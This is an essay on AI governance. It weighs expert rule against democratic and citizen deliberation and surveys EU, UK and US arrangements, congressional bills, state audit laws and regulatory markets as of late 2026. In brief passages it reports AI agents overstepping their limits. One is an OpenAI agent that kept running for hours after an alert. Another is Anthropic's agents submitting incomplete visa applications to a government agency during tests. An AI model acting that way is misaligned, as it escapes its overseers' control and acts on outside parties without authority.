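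Douglas accepts that values can influence how much evidence is enough, but not that they can replace evidence. Scientists have to make some of these choices themselves, since nobody could ask a legislature about every slide. But her argument is a reason for them to disclose the important ones, and for somebody who answers to the public to set the general standard. Otherwise, a company that picks the confidence level for its own safety tests also decides how much risk other people should bear.

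### Narrow knowledge and conflicts of interest

Someone who knows how a model works may know little about labour markets, copyright law or schools. Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist, gives the example of a task force on a national computing resource for AI researchers. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. But the main question was an economic one, whether the cost of computing was keeping newcomers out of the field. The task force's 104-page report covered that question in two paragraphs, and much of the rest was about the design of the resource.

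Mittelsteadt adds that, according to market research, computing costs are usually not a major barrier. That claim dates from 2023, and it was probably never true of companies that wanted to train a frontier model. His criticism of the task force is valid either way, because its members recommended a solution without establishing how serious the problem was.

Estlund, discussing an argument of Aristotle's, observes that the best candidate in an exam would do worse alone than the best several candidates working together, even though adding the others lowers the average ability. A group of excellent AI researchers might likewise make better rules if it admitted an employment lawyer and a nurse.

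Schmidt made a similar point in GZERO Media's *We have to control AI before it controls us*. He recalled Henry Kissinger's story about how physicists worked out the theory of nuclear deterrence with historians, social scientists and economists, and he wanted the same for AI. That view is hard to reconcile with leaving the rules to industry. At an event that MIT Sloan reported on, he described the heads of AI companies as "driven by revenue", whatever they say.

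Conflict of interest is another problem with rule by experts. Many of the people who know most about frontier models receive salaries, shares or research money from the companies that the rules would bind. Von Knebel describes how companies can influence regulators without bribery. They can send regulators too many documents to read or show them only favourable results. Regulators may also come to see company staff as colleagues and hope to work with them later.

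He cites the EU's expert group on AI, which had 52 members, only four of them ethicists. One participant complained of "extreme industrial weight". Some industry representatives thought that proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens were incompatible with a "positive vision", and the group removed them. Its members may all have been sincere, and other experts praised its guidelines. But outsiders could not easily tell whether the group had dropped the red lines because they were a bad idea or because they were inconvenient.

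An expert with a conflict of interest can still make a sound argument, and a regulator can check a calculation without asking who paid for it. She should be more careful with advice she has to take on trust. If a company's scientists would recommend light rules whether or not strict ones were necessary, their recommendation is not evidence that light rules are enough. She can give more weight to a call for rules that would cost the company money, but she should still ask whether they would cost its competitors more, as an expensive licence might.

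Public employees can have conflicts of interest too. Von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later take jobs in industry become more favourable to it in their last year in office. He also cites studies in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, so the prospect of an industry job does not always make an official lenient.

### A hundred failures a day

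Suppose an AI assistant fails in one of every 100,000 uses, and people use it 10 million times a day. It would fail about 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year. Researchers can estimate how often it fails, explain how uncertain that estimate is and find out what usually goes wrong.

Knowing that an AI assistant fails a hundred times a day is not enough to decide whether that number is acceptable. Hardly anyone would object if each failure meant that someone arrived at a restaurant after it had closed, but a hundred wrong doses of insulin a day could be a disaster. The decision also depends on how many such mistakes people would make without the assistant. If they would make 300 a day, the assistant prevents 200 on balance, though it may still harm some people who would have made no mistake on their own.

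Suppose the developer can replace the model with a revised version that fails less often overall, and that five percent of the model's users write in a minority language.

| | Current model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a day | 100 | 60 |
| In the majority language (9.5 million uses) | 95, or 1 in 100,000 | 10, or 1 in 950,000 |
| In the minority language (500,000 uses) | 5, or 1 in 100,000 | 50, or 1 in 10,000 |

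The revised model prevents 40 failures a day but makes the minority ten times as likely to suffer one. Engineers can measure both effects, and they may find a third version that avoids the tradeoff. If they can't, someone who wants the fewest failures will choose the revised model, and someone who thinks a minority should not face more risk to make the majority safer will keep the current one. The engineers' opinion on that choice deserves no more weight than the users'.

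Somebody also has to bear the cost. If each failure causes €1,000 of damage, the total is €100,000 a day. The company could cover this out of its profits, charge an extra cent per use, or leave the victims to pay. An economist can predict how each arrangement would affect prices and the company's efforts to prevent failures, but those predictions do not establish who ought to pay.

### Delegation to experts

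Democracies already let experts make many decisions. Central banks set interest rates, and medicines agencies decide which drugs may go on sale. A defender of expert rule may ask why computer scientists shouldn't decide which models are safe enough, if unelected economists can affect millions of mortgages.

Experts can make the rules if a legislature gives them the task. Economists at the Bank of England have power over interest rates because Parliament delegated it to the Bank, and Parliament can change the law. Their expertise is a good reason to choose them, but their authority comes from the delegation. Estlund's objection applies only to experts who claim authority because of what they know, so it does not rule out a strong AI agency with technical staff. It does apply to Schmidt's proposal, because no legislature would have authorised the companies to make rules for everyone else.

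A second reply is that voters are not obviously better. A review of Brennan's later book, *Against Democracy*, mentions election studies in which Americans consistently knew little about politics. In his paper on the electorate, Brennan cites evidence that voters punish politicians for bad weather and are systematically wrong about economics. Companies can influence elected politicians as well as regulators. Von Knebel reports that large telecommunications companies spent over $50 million lobbying Congress while it wrote the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which relaxed limits on media ownership.

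Estlund argues that democratic laws bind people partly because the procedure tends to produce better decisions than chance. If fairness were all that mattered, he says, a state could make its laws by tossing a coin. A jury's verdict similarly binds people because trials tend to convict the guilty. Juries make mistakes, but nobody may break into a prison to free someone he believes innocent. Estlund does not claim that voters are wise, and he accepts that experts might decide better than a democracy. But he thinks democracy is the best procedure among those acceptable to all qualified points of view.

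This defence fails if voters do worse than chance, as Brennan thinks the evidence on economics may show. But that evidence is about voters' own opinions, while legislators, who write most laws, can hold hearings and employ staff. It is therefore a weaker guide to whether legislators' AI rules would be worse than random ones. Brennan admits that his alternative, an exam, could also make decisions worse than they are now if it were badly run, and that a political party or interest group could take it over and use it to exclude opponents. He proposes a small trial first, perhaps in one American state.

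### Christiano's division of labour

The democratic theorist Thomas Christiano tries to combine popular rule with expert knowledge. In his view, citizens would need to know "an immense amount of social science" to choose wisely between policies, and they could not learn it all without giving up their other work. But he thinks they are competent to choose the *aims* of government. *Values Only Voting* (2017), a Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog post in which Brennan criticises the idea, describes the resulting division of labour, in which voters choose between values and experts find the best means to achieve them.

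For AI, citizens might decide that no model should make it much easier to build a biological weapon, and that sick people should get new treatments quickly. Experts would then work out which tests and restrictions would serve both aims. The proposal draws on what each group knows, and Estlund's objection is much weaker against it because the experts do not choose the rules' aims.

Aims are hard to separate from means. Suppose citizens choose the aim of reducing fraud by AI agents, and experts find that the most effective measure is to make everyone prove their identity before using one. This would also reduce people's privacy, which citizens value in its own right. If the experts adopt the measure without asking citizens, the experts have decided how much privacy to give up for less fraud.

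Citizens also revise their aims when they learn what achieving them would require. Many people would say that an AI system should never cause a death, but they might change their minds if they learned that the only way to ensure this was to switch off a system that saves a thousand lives for every death it causes.

Central banks have the same difficulty. The British government sets the Bank of England's inflation target, and the Bank chooses the interest rate that should achieve it. The EU treaties give the European Central Bank the aim of price stability, but the bank itself decided that this means 2% inflation. Even a precise target leaves some choices open. Bringing inflation down quickly may put more people out of work than bringing it down slowly, so choosing the speed partly means deciding whose losses matter more.

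Ilya Somin, a legal scholar, argues on The Volokh Conspiracy that good values are no substitute for knowledge, and that having them may even mean voters need to know more. Someone who votes for safer AI has to know something about AI to tell whether the government has made it safer. Somin would reduce what governments do so that voters need to know less. In AI, that would leave more decisions to the companies, whose work voters find at least as hard to check as the government's.

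Christiano has argued that citizens can check experts indirectly. Policy advisers understand part of what the scientists know, politicians understand part of what their advisers know, and so on down to interested citizens. People can catch errors where their knowledge overlaps. This seems realistic for economics, where many people outside the central bank have some training. It works less well for frontier AI while companies keep the important evidence to themselves, which is another reason to give outside evaluators access to it.

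### Citizens' assemblies on technical subjects

Citizens can consider aims and means together more easily if they have time to learn about both. A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen at random to resemble the population, who hear evidence from experts, question them and then make recommendations. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make the decisions?* (2026) recommends using such groups mostly for questions about values, though it accepts that these cannot be fully separated from technical ones. It says well-designed groups have a record of good decisions even on highly technical subjects, and cites the work of Sciencewise, a publicly funded body in the UK. The foundation promotes this kind of deliberation, so its verdict is not independent evidence.

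*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), by Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, describes two British citizens' juries, each made up of 18 people who met for five days. The jurors compared very accurate AI systems that could not explain their decisions with less accurate ones that could. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but valued an explanation at least as much as accuracy for selecting job applicants and deciding how to deal with offenders.

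Their answers were more useful than a general demand for "explainable AI" because they fit the different purposes an explanation can serve. A rejected applicant may want to challenge the decision, while a stroke patient mostly wants the right treatment. But 36 people are a small sample, and the organisers decided which experts the jurors heard. The organisers also told them to assume that more accurate systems explained less, which is not true of every system. The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary people can reason about such a choice, but weaker evidence of what the British public would prefer.

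A larger example is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate of 2019 and 2020. Its 150 randomly chosen members worked on subjects such as building insulation, farming and transport, and agreed on 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three, and the government weakened many others. At their last meeting, the members gave the government's response low marks. They had shown that they could learn enough to write detailed proposals, though this does not show how good the proposals were.

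The government's response disappointed the members, but it would be hard to argue that they had a right to more. Nobody had elected them, and the rest of the population had not agreed to obey them. Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?", applies to 150 well-briefed citizens as much as to 150 computer scientists. An assembly can give a legislature an informed view of what the public would accept, and the legislature can be required to answer in writing, but the legislature still decides.

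Whoever organises an assembly can also influence its conclusions by choosing the question and speakers. A government could test for this by giving the same question to two assemblies with different organisers. It might ask both whether to approve the revised assistant, which fails 60 times a day, mostly in the minority language. If the assemblies disagreed, the government could compare what each had heard, and it should hesitate to claim that either spoke for the public.

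## Who makes the rules for AI now, and what part do technical experts play?

In the EU, the US and the UK, legislatures and public authorities issue the binding rules for AI, and courts can strike many of them down. Technical experts test AI models, draft codes and standards, and advise officials. Lawmakers have rarely decided how much risk is acceptable, so the companies that build the models mostly decide that themselves, at least at first.

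The table shows who plays each part in December 2026. The last two rows are proposals.

| Arrangement | Who finds the facts? | Who sets the acceptable risk? | Who issues the binding rule? | Who can overturn it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Developers, the European Commission's AI Office and experts it appoints | The developer first, though the AI Office can object | EU legislators, with the Commission as enforcer | EU courts, or legislators by amending the law |
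| EU, high-risk systems | Mostly the provider | The provider, guided by standards from private bodies | EU legislators, with national authorities as enforcers | National and EU courts, or legislators |
| UK | Developers, and the AI Security Institute if they agree | The developer, unless a regulator for that field has set a limit | Parliament and existing regulators, but nobody specifically for frontier models | Courts can quash a regulator's rule, and Parliament can change any law |
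| US federal government | Developers, and government testers if developers agree | The developer | Nobody for frontier safety in general, though officials have used export controls | Courts, Congress or a later president |
| California and Illinois | Developers, and in Illinois also auditors they hire | The developer | The state legislature | Courts, or Congress by passing a law that overrides the state's |
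| FRONTIER Act, a US bill | Developers and licensed private verifiers | Congress in general terms, and verifiers in each case | Congress and the Commerce Department | Federal courts, or Congress |
| Regulatory market | Licensed private regulators | The government | The government sets the outcome, and private regulators set the details | Courts, or the government by withdrawing a licence |

### The European Union

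The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The office can demand documents and can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine.

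A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. The panel can issue a "qualified alert", with its reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or thinks that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission, which the European Parliament can dismiss, then decides whether to act. The panel also cannot demand documents from a company itself and has to ask the Commission to do so.

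Experts had more influence over the code of practice for these models. Independent chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted it after consulting about a thousand participants, and the Commission and the member states judged it adequate. Under its safety chapter, each company writes its own criteria for when a systemic risk is acceptable and decides whether its model meets them. The AI Office can object that the criteria are too loose.

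The Commission asked two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for high-risk systems. Their members are national standards bodies, and many of the people on their committees work for companies. Providers do not have to follow the standards, but once the Commission lists one in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system built to it meets the requirements that standard covers. For most high-risk uses, the provider then certifies its own system.

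The standards bodies missed their deadline of August 2025. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that providers are now setting the standards. If a government agency uses an AI system to look for benefit fraud, and no standard limits how many honest claimants the system may flag, the agency or its supplier picks a limit and writes it down. If a claimant later sues, that document may be the most detailed account of good practice that the court has, and later cases may refer to it.

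Some of the missing details are value judgements. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and to allow effective human oversight, but the most accurate system may be one that nobody can effectively oversee. The Act leaves that conflict to be settled in the standards. If there is no standard, an engineer at the company decides how much accuracy to give up for oversight.

US employment law shows how a good technical rule can make a general law more specific. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids unjustified racial and sexual disparities in hiring but does not specify how to measure them. In 1978 federal agencies published guidelines for measuring them. For example, if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of a disparity. They wrote the guidelines for paper-and-pencil tests, and Just Security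 points out that nobody has written equivalent ones for hiring tools based on machine learning.

A legislature can also leave out so much detail that a law is hard to judge. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that died in 2025, left the definition of "high-impact" systems and many of the duties to later regulations. Critics said they could not evaluate rules that did not exist yet.

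The criticism of the AI Act is partly premature. Its duties for high-risk systems do not bind providers until December 2027 at the earliest, and a standard on risk management, EN 18228, has since taken shape. If the standards bodies fail, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself. A court can also reject a company's interpretation of the law, though it may be reluctant once hundreds of systems rely on that interpretation.

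### The United Kingdom

The AI Security Institute, part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. It has no statutory powers, so it cannot demand access or delay a release. If it finds a dangerous ability, it can tell the company and ministers, but the company decides what to do.

Other British regulators do have legal powers. The data protection regulator can fine a company that misuses personal data, and the medicines regulator can keep an unsafe medical device off the market. But no regulator is responsible for the safety of general-purpose models themselves.

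On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A week earlier, a government update on AI had listed no bill on frontier models. Ministers do not have to follow the committee's recommendation.

A right of access would protect the testers' independence. A company that dislikes the institute's findings can now refuse to take part next time, and testers who know this may hesitate to publish bad news. But companies may share more with a partner than with an authority that can fine them. Parliament could give the institute a right to test models and give a separate regulator the power to act on the results.

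### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

No federal law in the United States sets safety requirements specifically for frontier models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, publishes voluntary guidance and tests models when their developers agree. Its appropriation is $15 million a year, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

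President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created another voluntary arrangement. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials finished the detailed framework by 1 August. In Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, people familiar with the plans said that leading developers had not seen the framework before a White House briefing, and the White House would not comment on whether it would be published. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what model behaviour would concern the testers.

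*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how, ten days after the order, the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock objects that officials had to improvise with powers Congress had not designed for frontier AI, and that Anthropic got no due process. He takes no position on whether the government was right about the danger. The episode shows that a government without a licensing law may still stop a release, but with fewer safeguards for the company.

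On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies promised to try to keep their tools from hacking other systems. They also agreed to work with independent auditors who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. An auditor who applies that test literally can report that a model departs from its designers' intentions, but not that the intentions were too risky.

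The accord is voluntary, but it could have legal effects. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that such commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. In a negligence case, a victim could cite the accord as evidence of what a careful developer does.

Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate the government's work on AI. It reports to him and his chief of staff. AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) notes that its head, the director of national intelligence, is a Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry. The other leaders run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering, and the government's personnel office. A lawyer can lead such a body well if technical staff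 advise him, as departmental staff advise ministers, but someone must be able to tell him when a company's reassurance is wrong.

The task force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to send its recommendations to the president. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force is considering mandatory incident reports. As an example, Clayton cited 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted to the State Department during tests. He said that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. That is a statement of policy, and a court would still have to decide whether the company is legally responsible.

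On 3 December members of the force met the six companies to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies are also to announce a process for internal controls by that day and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Each company can choose its own auditor, and the government has announced no penalty for missing a date.

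### Three bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want binding rules. Three of their proposals would divide the work quite differently:

| Proposal | Who tests? | Who sets the standard? | Who can block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | The developer, with a licensed private verifier for the largest companies | Congress defines acceptable risk, and the Commerce Department writes minimum rules | The Secretary of Commerce, if a catastrophic risk is imminent |
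| SAFE AI Act (November 2026 outline) | The developer, with an outside check | Congress sets federal requirements, and states may go further | The federal government, in a serious and immediate danger |
| American AI Security Act (November 2026) | The National Security Agency (NSA) | The Commerce Department, with the Defense Department and the NSA | The government, since release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations |

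Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and license private "independent verification organizations". A developer would have to hire one if, over three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The organization would assess the developer's safeguards and report at least every six months. Panels of experts could advise the Under Secretary on which organizations to license.

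Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company's safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that will bring $20 billion in benefits would pass even if it had a 10% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, because the expected loss is $10 billion. A legislature that considered this too dangerous could add a maximum probability of disaster. The verifier would also have to make a nontechnical judgment about the value of benefits as different as faster diagnoses and cheaper software.

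The Under Secretary could raise the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations but could not lower it. If developers learned to build an equally dangerous model with less computation, only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains the emergency procedure. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order expires after 45 days, and a final order expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary bears the burden of proof, and can then go to court. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on these grounds, so officials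 could not improvise with export controls for this purpose again.

The July text would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier developers. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would preserve more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A court would probably have to decide which laws are more protective, since a state might, for example, require more frequent but less detailed audits. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that the revision would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models, and that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

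The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November and are still seeking advice on the text. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models. States could adopt stronger protections. The sponsors' aims are close to those of the revised FRONTIER Act, so the two bills will probably differ mainly in details such as who checks the companies' work.

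The American AI Security Act comes closest to prior approval. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after a substantial modification. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, so an understaffed agency would let through models it had not finished testing.

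The sponsors also disagree about who has the necessary expertise. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer said that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. In its answers on an earlier draft, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan argued that private verifiers are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Both can be right about different risks. Testing whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon requires knowing secrets about nuclear weapons, while checking whether a company follows its own safety framework mostly requires access to the company.

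None of these proposals is likely to pass soon. Bills that have not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate. Fifty-six senators is short of the 60 votes most bills need to advance in the Senate, and the party is well short in either chamber of the two-thirds majority needed to override a presidential veto. AP reports that lawmakers have not agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones.

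### Who interprets an unclear law

A US agency that receives new powers over AI will have less say over what its statute means than agencies once had. For forty years, courts followed a rule from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). If Congress had not clearly answered a question about a statute's meaning, the judge accepted the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable, even if the judge preferred another.

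The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Herring fishermen had challenged a rule that made them pay for government-approved observers on their boats, although the statute did not clearly authorise the charge. The majority held that interpreting statutes is the courts' job and that agencies have no special competence in it. Judges may still learn from an agency's view, but they must decide for themselves which reading is best. At the hearing, Justice Elena Kagan, who later dissented, cited AI as a subject on which Congress knows it will leave gaps and would want experts to fill them.

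For example, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a "loss of control" but does not define the term. It is unclear whether the term would cover an agent that keeps running for two and a half hours after an alert, as OpenAI's did in September. Under *Chevron*, a court would have accepted any reasonable answer from the Commerce Department. Now a judge would decide, perhaps years after the incident.

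*Loper Bright* leaves two important roles for agencies and their experts. Courts still generally defer to an agency's findings of fact if the evidence supports them. If the department's scientists found that a model gave useful help with a pathogen, a judge would not normally repeat their tests, but she would decide what the bill means by assistance "that is not publicly available". Congress can also expressly authorise an agency to define a term. The FRONTIER Act does this for "substantial modification" by requiring the Under Secretary to set the criteria. A court would then mainly check whether the criteria were reasonable and within Congress's limits.

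Bullock applies the same caution to the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. The draft would have penalised developers for failing to hire a verifier, but did not clearly require them to follow the verifier's recommendations. An agency might once have filled that gap by regulation, but courts have become sceptical of such regulations, so he advises Congress to write the duty into the statute.

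### State laws on audits

States have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but largely lets them decide what goes in it. Bullock points out that xAI meets the law's requirements with a short framework that describes its practices in general terms, and that the law provides no realistic way to demand more.

Illinois's SB 315 also requires third-party audits. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have "demonstrated competence". Such standards have existed for decades in financial auditing but are still being developed for frontier AI, and the law does not expressly authorise any state agency to write them. Auditors may therefore decide much of what the law requires in practice, as providers may in Europe.

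Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the state's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models. Developers could have chosen whether to seek a certificate, and those certified would have had a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. Illinois, by contrast, requires an audit but does not license the auditors. The FRONTIER Act would require audits of the largest companies and license the auditors.

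Federal pressure can also lead a state to drop an AI law. A December 2025 executive order directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a law based on giving notice. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor an agency can override state law without authority from Congress. That is the usual constitutional position, but the Colorado case suggests that a lawsuit can lead a state to change its law without a judgment.

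### Regulatory markets

Licensed verifiers are a step towards a broader idea. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that private regulators should compete for developers' business under government supervision. The system would work as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum number of deaths per billion kilometres for self-driving cars.
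2. Private organisations devise methods of achieving it and apply for licences to act as regulators.
3. The government licenses those whose methods it expects to work.
4. Every developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but may choose which one.
5. That regulator sets detailed requirements and checks that the developer meets them.
6. The government monitors the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose developers miss the target.

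The government makes the value judgements and leaves the methods to specialists. Private regulators can pay salaries that a public agency cannot, and a regulator with a cheaper or better test can win customers from the others. This arrangement also avoids a statute that names a particular test and is out of date a year later.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later advised the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary version in 2025. The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. If a private body negligently ignored violations, it could lose its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose that protection. This would give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But people harmed by misuse would lose a possible source of compensation, and a company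 that expected few lawsuits might not join. SB 813 followed a similar plan.

The main objection is that private regulators may compete to be the most lenient. Bullock expects this under the Illinois law because auditors there depend on the companies they audit for their income.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports him. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that auditors commonly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants went on to pollute less.

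In reply to the objection, Hadfield and Clark say that the government supervises the regulators. A lenient regulator would miss its target and lose its licence, so private regulators would have to compete on cost and quality rather than on leniency. This is convincing for self-driving cars, because accidents are frequent enough that an authority could soon see whether cars under one regulator crashed twice as often as cars under another.

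It is much less convincing for catastrophes. Suppose developers under a careful regulator have a 0.1% chance of causing one each year, and developers under a lenient regulator have a 1% chance. The lenient regulator has a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 99% for the careful one. An official who thought it 50% likely that a regulator was lenient should still think it about 48% likely after ten years without a catastrophe. She would have to judge the regulator's methods directly, which takes much of the expertise that the market was supposed to provide.

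The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Congress's auditor would report each year on whether verifiers remained independent. But developers would still choose their verifiers. The Gujarat results suggest a stronger design, in which the Under Secretary assigns verifiers at random, pays them from a levy on developers, and has government testers repeat a sample of their work.

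### What AI companies propose for themselves

OpenAI's published blueprint for a federal framework mainly calls for evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits, and checks before the government buys a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that all four depend on methods and documents that do not exist yet. It says the blueprint lists as obligations what are actually steps in a sequence. If Congress required audits before anyone had agreed on evaluation methods, auditors would probably borrow the methods of the companies they audit.

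Trade groups put more weight on having a single set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the association expects from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. A company that operates in fifty states can reasonably object to fifty sets of paperwork, but that is a reason to make the rules uniform and does not show how strict they should be.

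Critics suspect that large companies ask for regulation to keep out competitors. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Later that year Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture their regulators. Meta also had an interest in the dispute, because it gave away models that a licensing system might have restricted.

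The economic argument is sound in general. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 20% for one with $50 million. But the argument applies only if the smaller company has to comply. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to publish a safety framework only if it spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and hire a verifier only if it spent at least $10 billion. Those thresholds exempt nearly every new company, and the largest developers would bear most of the cost. A requirement that applied to every developer, or a licence that only companies with large legal departments could obtain, would deserve more suspicion.

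Established companies can also gain an advantage without any new law. The six signatories of the White House accord are due to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January. Arnold & Porter's analysis suggests that courts might treat those standards as reasonable conduct for the whole industry. A newcomer could then have to meet requirements that its largest competitors wrote for themselves.
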